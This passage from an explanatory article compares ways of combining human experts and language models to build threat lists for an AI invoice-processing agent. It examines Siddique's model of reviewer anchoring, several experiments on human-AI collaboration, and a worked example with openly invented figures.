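| A person lists issues first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

The surprising prediction is that a person who reviews an AI's draft finds less than the same person working alone. If the reviewer searched as well as usual, they would find 85% of the 35% that the AI missed, and the total would be 95%. Siddique assumes that four things get in the way:

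- The draft shapes how the reviewer thinks about the system, so only 80% of the possible issues remain easy to think of.
- The reviewer spends 70% of the effort checking the draft, which leaves 30% for finding what it lacks.
- The reviewer doubts findings that the AI didn't make, and keeps only 70% of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time available to 60%.

Multiplying these together gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.10, so the reviewer keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the draft lacks:

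0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

Each effect is plausible. If the model's list for the invoice agent has ten entries about hidden instructions and none about staff, a reviewer could easily spend the whole review on hidden instructions. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

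### Do the numbers hold up?

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured any of these values in safety work, but argues that the general conclusions hold across a wide range of values. The conclusion about reviewing a draft is fairly robust if the AI really finds only 65%, because the reviewer would then have to keep 67% of their usual ability, instead of the assumed 10%, to match a person working alone.

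A better AI changes the answer. Siddique prints a break-even point of 0.74, meaning that reviewing a draft does no harm if the AI finds at least 74% of the issues. The paper's own formula gives 0.84:

(0.85 − 0.086) / (1 − 0.086) = 0.84

Here 0.086 is the reviewer's chance of finding an issue that the draft lacks. In the test by Adamov and colleagues, GPT-5's best single list covered 86% of the flaws planted in a banking application. Reviewing a draft may already be good enough for technical flaws like those. A model that lacks information about how the clerk works will probably cover well under 84% of the threats that depend on it.

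The 88% for separate lists is harder to defend. It assumes three people, while the other figures assume one. With one person and the AI, the formula gives 84%, which is impossible because the person alone finds 85% and the merged list includes everything the person found. The formula subtracts 12 percentage points for blind spots that people and AI share, which is too much for a person who misses only 15%.

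Siddique also makes that subtraction only for separate lists. Without it, the predicted share for one person and the AI working separately would be 95%, higher than the 90% predicted when the person goes first and the AI looks for gaps, so the model is not a good reason to prefer either arrangement. The same formula gives 88% for the three people without the AI, so almost all of the predicted gain over one person comes from the two extra people.

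The formulas also leave out false items. They assume that a reviewer keeps every correct item in the AI's draft, but they don't count the hours the reviewer spends rejecting the false ones.

The advice that still holds is to have people write their own lists before they see a model's. This takes little effort, and it protects against the effects Siddique describes even if they are much weaker than the paper assumes.

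### What experiments have found

Qi and colleagues compared three ways for experts to use ChatGPT in an STPA. In the first, the experts made a single request and took the answer. In the second, they led ChatGPT through the steps one at a time but didn't examine its answers along the way. In the third, they analyzed each answer and used their own knowledge to write the next question.

A single request to ChatGPT produced some unsafe control actions that human experts' published analyses lacked, but missed others that they contained. The step-by-step approach found everything the experts had published and more. The third approach found the most, but also took the most time and skill. The study did not include experts who spent the same extra time without ChatGPT, so some of the gain may come from the additional work. It covered two systems and one version of ChatGPT from 2023.

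A prompt template built around the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general template that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. A company could use the general template to collect threats and the specific one to write them up.

Fraunhofer IKS reports that its tool compared less favorably with experts. The tool expands a short description, an engineer reviews the result, and the tool then uses safety documents to propose hazards. In a limited manufacturing example, it produced better hazards than an ordinary chatbot and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but its results were less complete than those of experts working alone. Fraunhofer IKS gives no figures in its summary, so the gap could be small or large.

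These results may not conflict. Qi and colleagues compared their results with published lists, which can be short, and experts did much of the thinking in their best arrangement. Fraunhofer's tool was meant to save experts' time, and experts who spend less time on an analysis will probably add less to it.

### Can people tell good suggestions from bad ones?

Any combination that includes a model's list needs someone to reject the false items. Mbaka and Tuma tested this in a pilot for a larger experiment. They gave 41 master's students ten real threats and ten invented ones, concerning two common software tasks. Some students could ask ChatGPT about each threat, some had a data flow diagram, some had both and some had neither. These are the averages:

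| Help available | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | Invented threats accepted, out of 10 | Correct verdicts, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Diagram and ChatGPT | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

Students with only ChatGPT accepted more real threats than students with no help, but they also accepted more invented ones, so their overall accuracy was almost the same. Those with both kinds of help were only slightly more accurate than chance. Every student who used ChatGPT accepted its first piece of advice.

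With only about ten students per group, chance could explain some of the differences. Most of the students using ChatGPT were also new to security, and they used GPT-3.5. A newer model would probably give better advice, but a habit of accepting the first answer is dangerous with any model that makes mistakes, and the habit is harder to notice when mistakes are rare. If the invoice company uses a chatbot to write its list of threats, it shouldn't rely on one to check the list.

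Many more studies have examined people and AI working together on other tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

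The second finding does not rule out a benefit from combining methods, because many of the tasks behind it call for a single answer. If a doctor and an AI disagree about a diagnosis, choosing between them may discard the right one, whereas a threat list can keep both suggestions. Vaccaro's earlier analysis of 106 experiments, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes it, found losses when people and AI made decisions together and gains when they created content. Writing a threat list is closer to creating content, while deleting threats from it is a decision, so the losses are more likely at the deletion stage.

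Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation across studies, but it fits the fact that merging in a second list of threats helps most when that list covers what the first one misses.

### The closest thing to a trial of all three

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of language models in safety engineering, concludes that researchers have tested many of these tools only on limited examples and have too little evidence that the tools help experts. A fair test would have a guideword team, a group of unguided experts and a language model each list threats for the same AI system. Researchers would then check every item and merge the lists in different combinations.

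Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, come closest. They ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI system and ways to reduce the risks. Of the six workshops on a companion chatbot, two used free discussion, two used a method for tracing chains of consequences, and two used a method for imagining what a particular person affected by the system would see, think and feel. In each pair, only one team had an assistant based on GPT-4.1.

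The structured methods had a clear advantage over free discussion, so the remaining four workshops used only those. They discussed an AI system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. The counts below combine the methods:

| | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, all items | 163 | 242 | 48% |
| Chatbot, risks only | 80 | 96 | 20% |
| Kidney system, all items | 98 | 138 | 41% |
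| Kidney system, risks only | 42 | 46 | 10% |

Govers and colleagues report 48% more items for the chatbot and 22% more for the kidney system. But the 22% matches the increase in benefits alone, and the kidney system's total in their table rose by 41%. Most of the extra items were benefits and remedies. Risks, which matter most for threat modeling, increased much less.

Raters considered the chatbot risks from teams with AI more plausible and more severe than those from teams without it. For the kidney system, the ratings did not differ significantly on either measure, which may mean that the assistant helps less with specialized subjects. The teams' own risks were more often about society or the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. This is encouraging because it suggests that people and the assistant miss somewhat different risks.

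The teams also used the assistant much as Siddique would recommend. Most turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from it. One participant said the team became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure, so a company should leave enough time in a meeting to review the model's list carefully.

Each combination of system, method and assistance had only one workshop, so an unusually talkative team could account for much of any difference. Govers and colleagues had no reference list of real risks, so the counts can't measure recall. They also didn't test a list written by a model alone, and neither structured method in the study examines a system part by part as a HAZOP does.

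### A combined list for the invoice agent

The company could combine the methods in four steps. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the total of 100 real threats, which a real company would never know.

1. **People list first.** The clerk, the payables manager and the security engineer each spend an hour writing down threats alone. They produce 50 entries, with 35 different real threats among them. The clerk mentions the batch approvals.
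2. **The model fills the grid.** Software creates a slot for each of the 126 deviations in the company's HAZOP, and a model drafts an answer for each. The payables manager and the security engineer review the drafts together, at three minutes per slot. They find 30 more real threats, including an agent that sends out suppliers' bank details.
3. **The model looks for gaps.** The company gives the model the list so far and asks what is missing. It makes several requests, each from a different starting point, such as a fraudster's plans or the morning after an outage. The model suggests 80 threats. The security engineer checks each for five minutes and finds ten that are new and real.
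4. **A person merges duplicates.** Software groups similar entries, and the payables manager spends two hours deciding which describe the same threat. This adds no threats, but it produces a list that people can use.

| Step | Entries to read | New real threats | Person-hours | Time per new threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People list first | 50 | 35 | 3 | 5 minutes |
| The model fills the grid | 126 | 30 | 12.6 | 25 minutes |
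| The model looks for gaps | 80 | 10 | 6.7 | 40 minutes |
| A person merges duplicates | The whole list | 0 | 2 | – |
| Total | | 75 | 24.3 | |

The process takes about half the 50 person-hours that a five-person HAZOP would need, and it still misses 25 threats.

The table favors whichever step comes first, because threats that every method would have found are counted under that step. Suppose the two steps with the model would also have found 25 of the 35 threats on the people's lists. The three hours spent on those lists then added only ten threats that the company would otherwise have missed, at 18 minutes each. That is still less time per threat than any other part of the process took, and the ten probably include the batch approvals.

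A model's draft is most likely to discourage people from thinking for themselves when they work on the grid. For the 21 slots that concern bank details, where a mistake would do the most harm, the two reviewers could write their own answers before opening the model's. At five minutes per slot for each reviewer, this would add 3.5 person-hours.

If the company also wants a capture-recapture estimate of how many threats it has missed, the model has to write a list without seeing the employees' lists. The company can request that list during the first step, while the three employees are writing theirs, and keep it hidden from them until they finish. If the model sees their lists first, the company can't use the overlap to estimate how many threats both missed.

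The company can replace the invented numbers with its own by recording which step produced each entry and how long the review took. If the search for gaps produces one real threat in ten hours, the company can spend that time on a longer interview with the clerk when it next updates the list.
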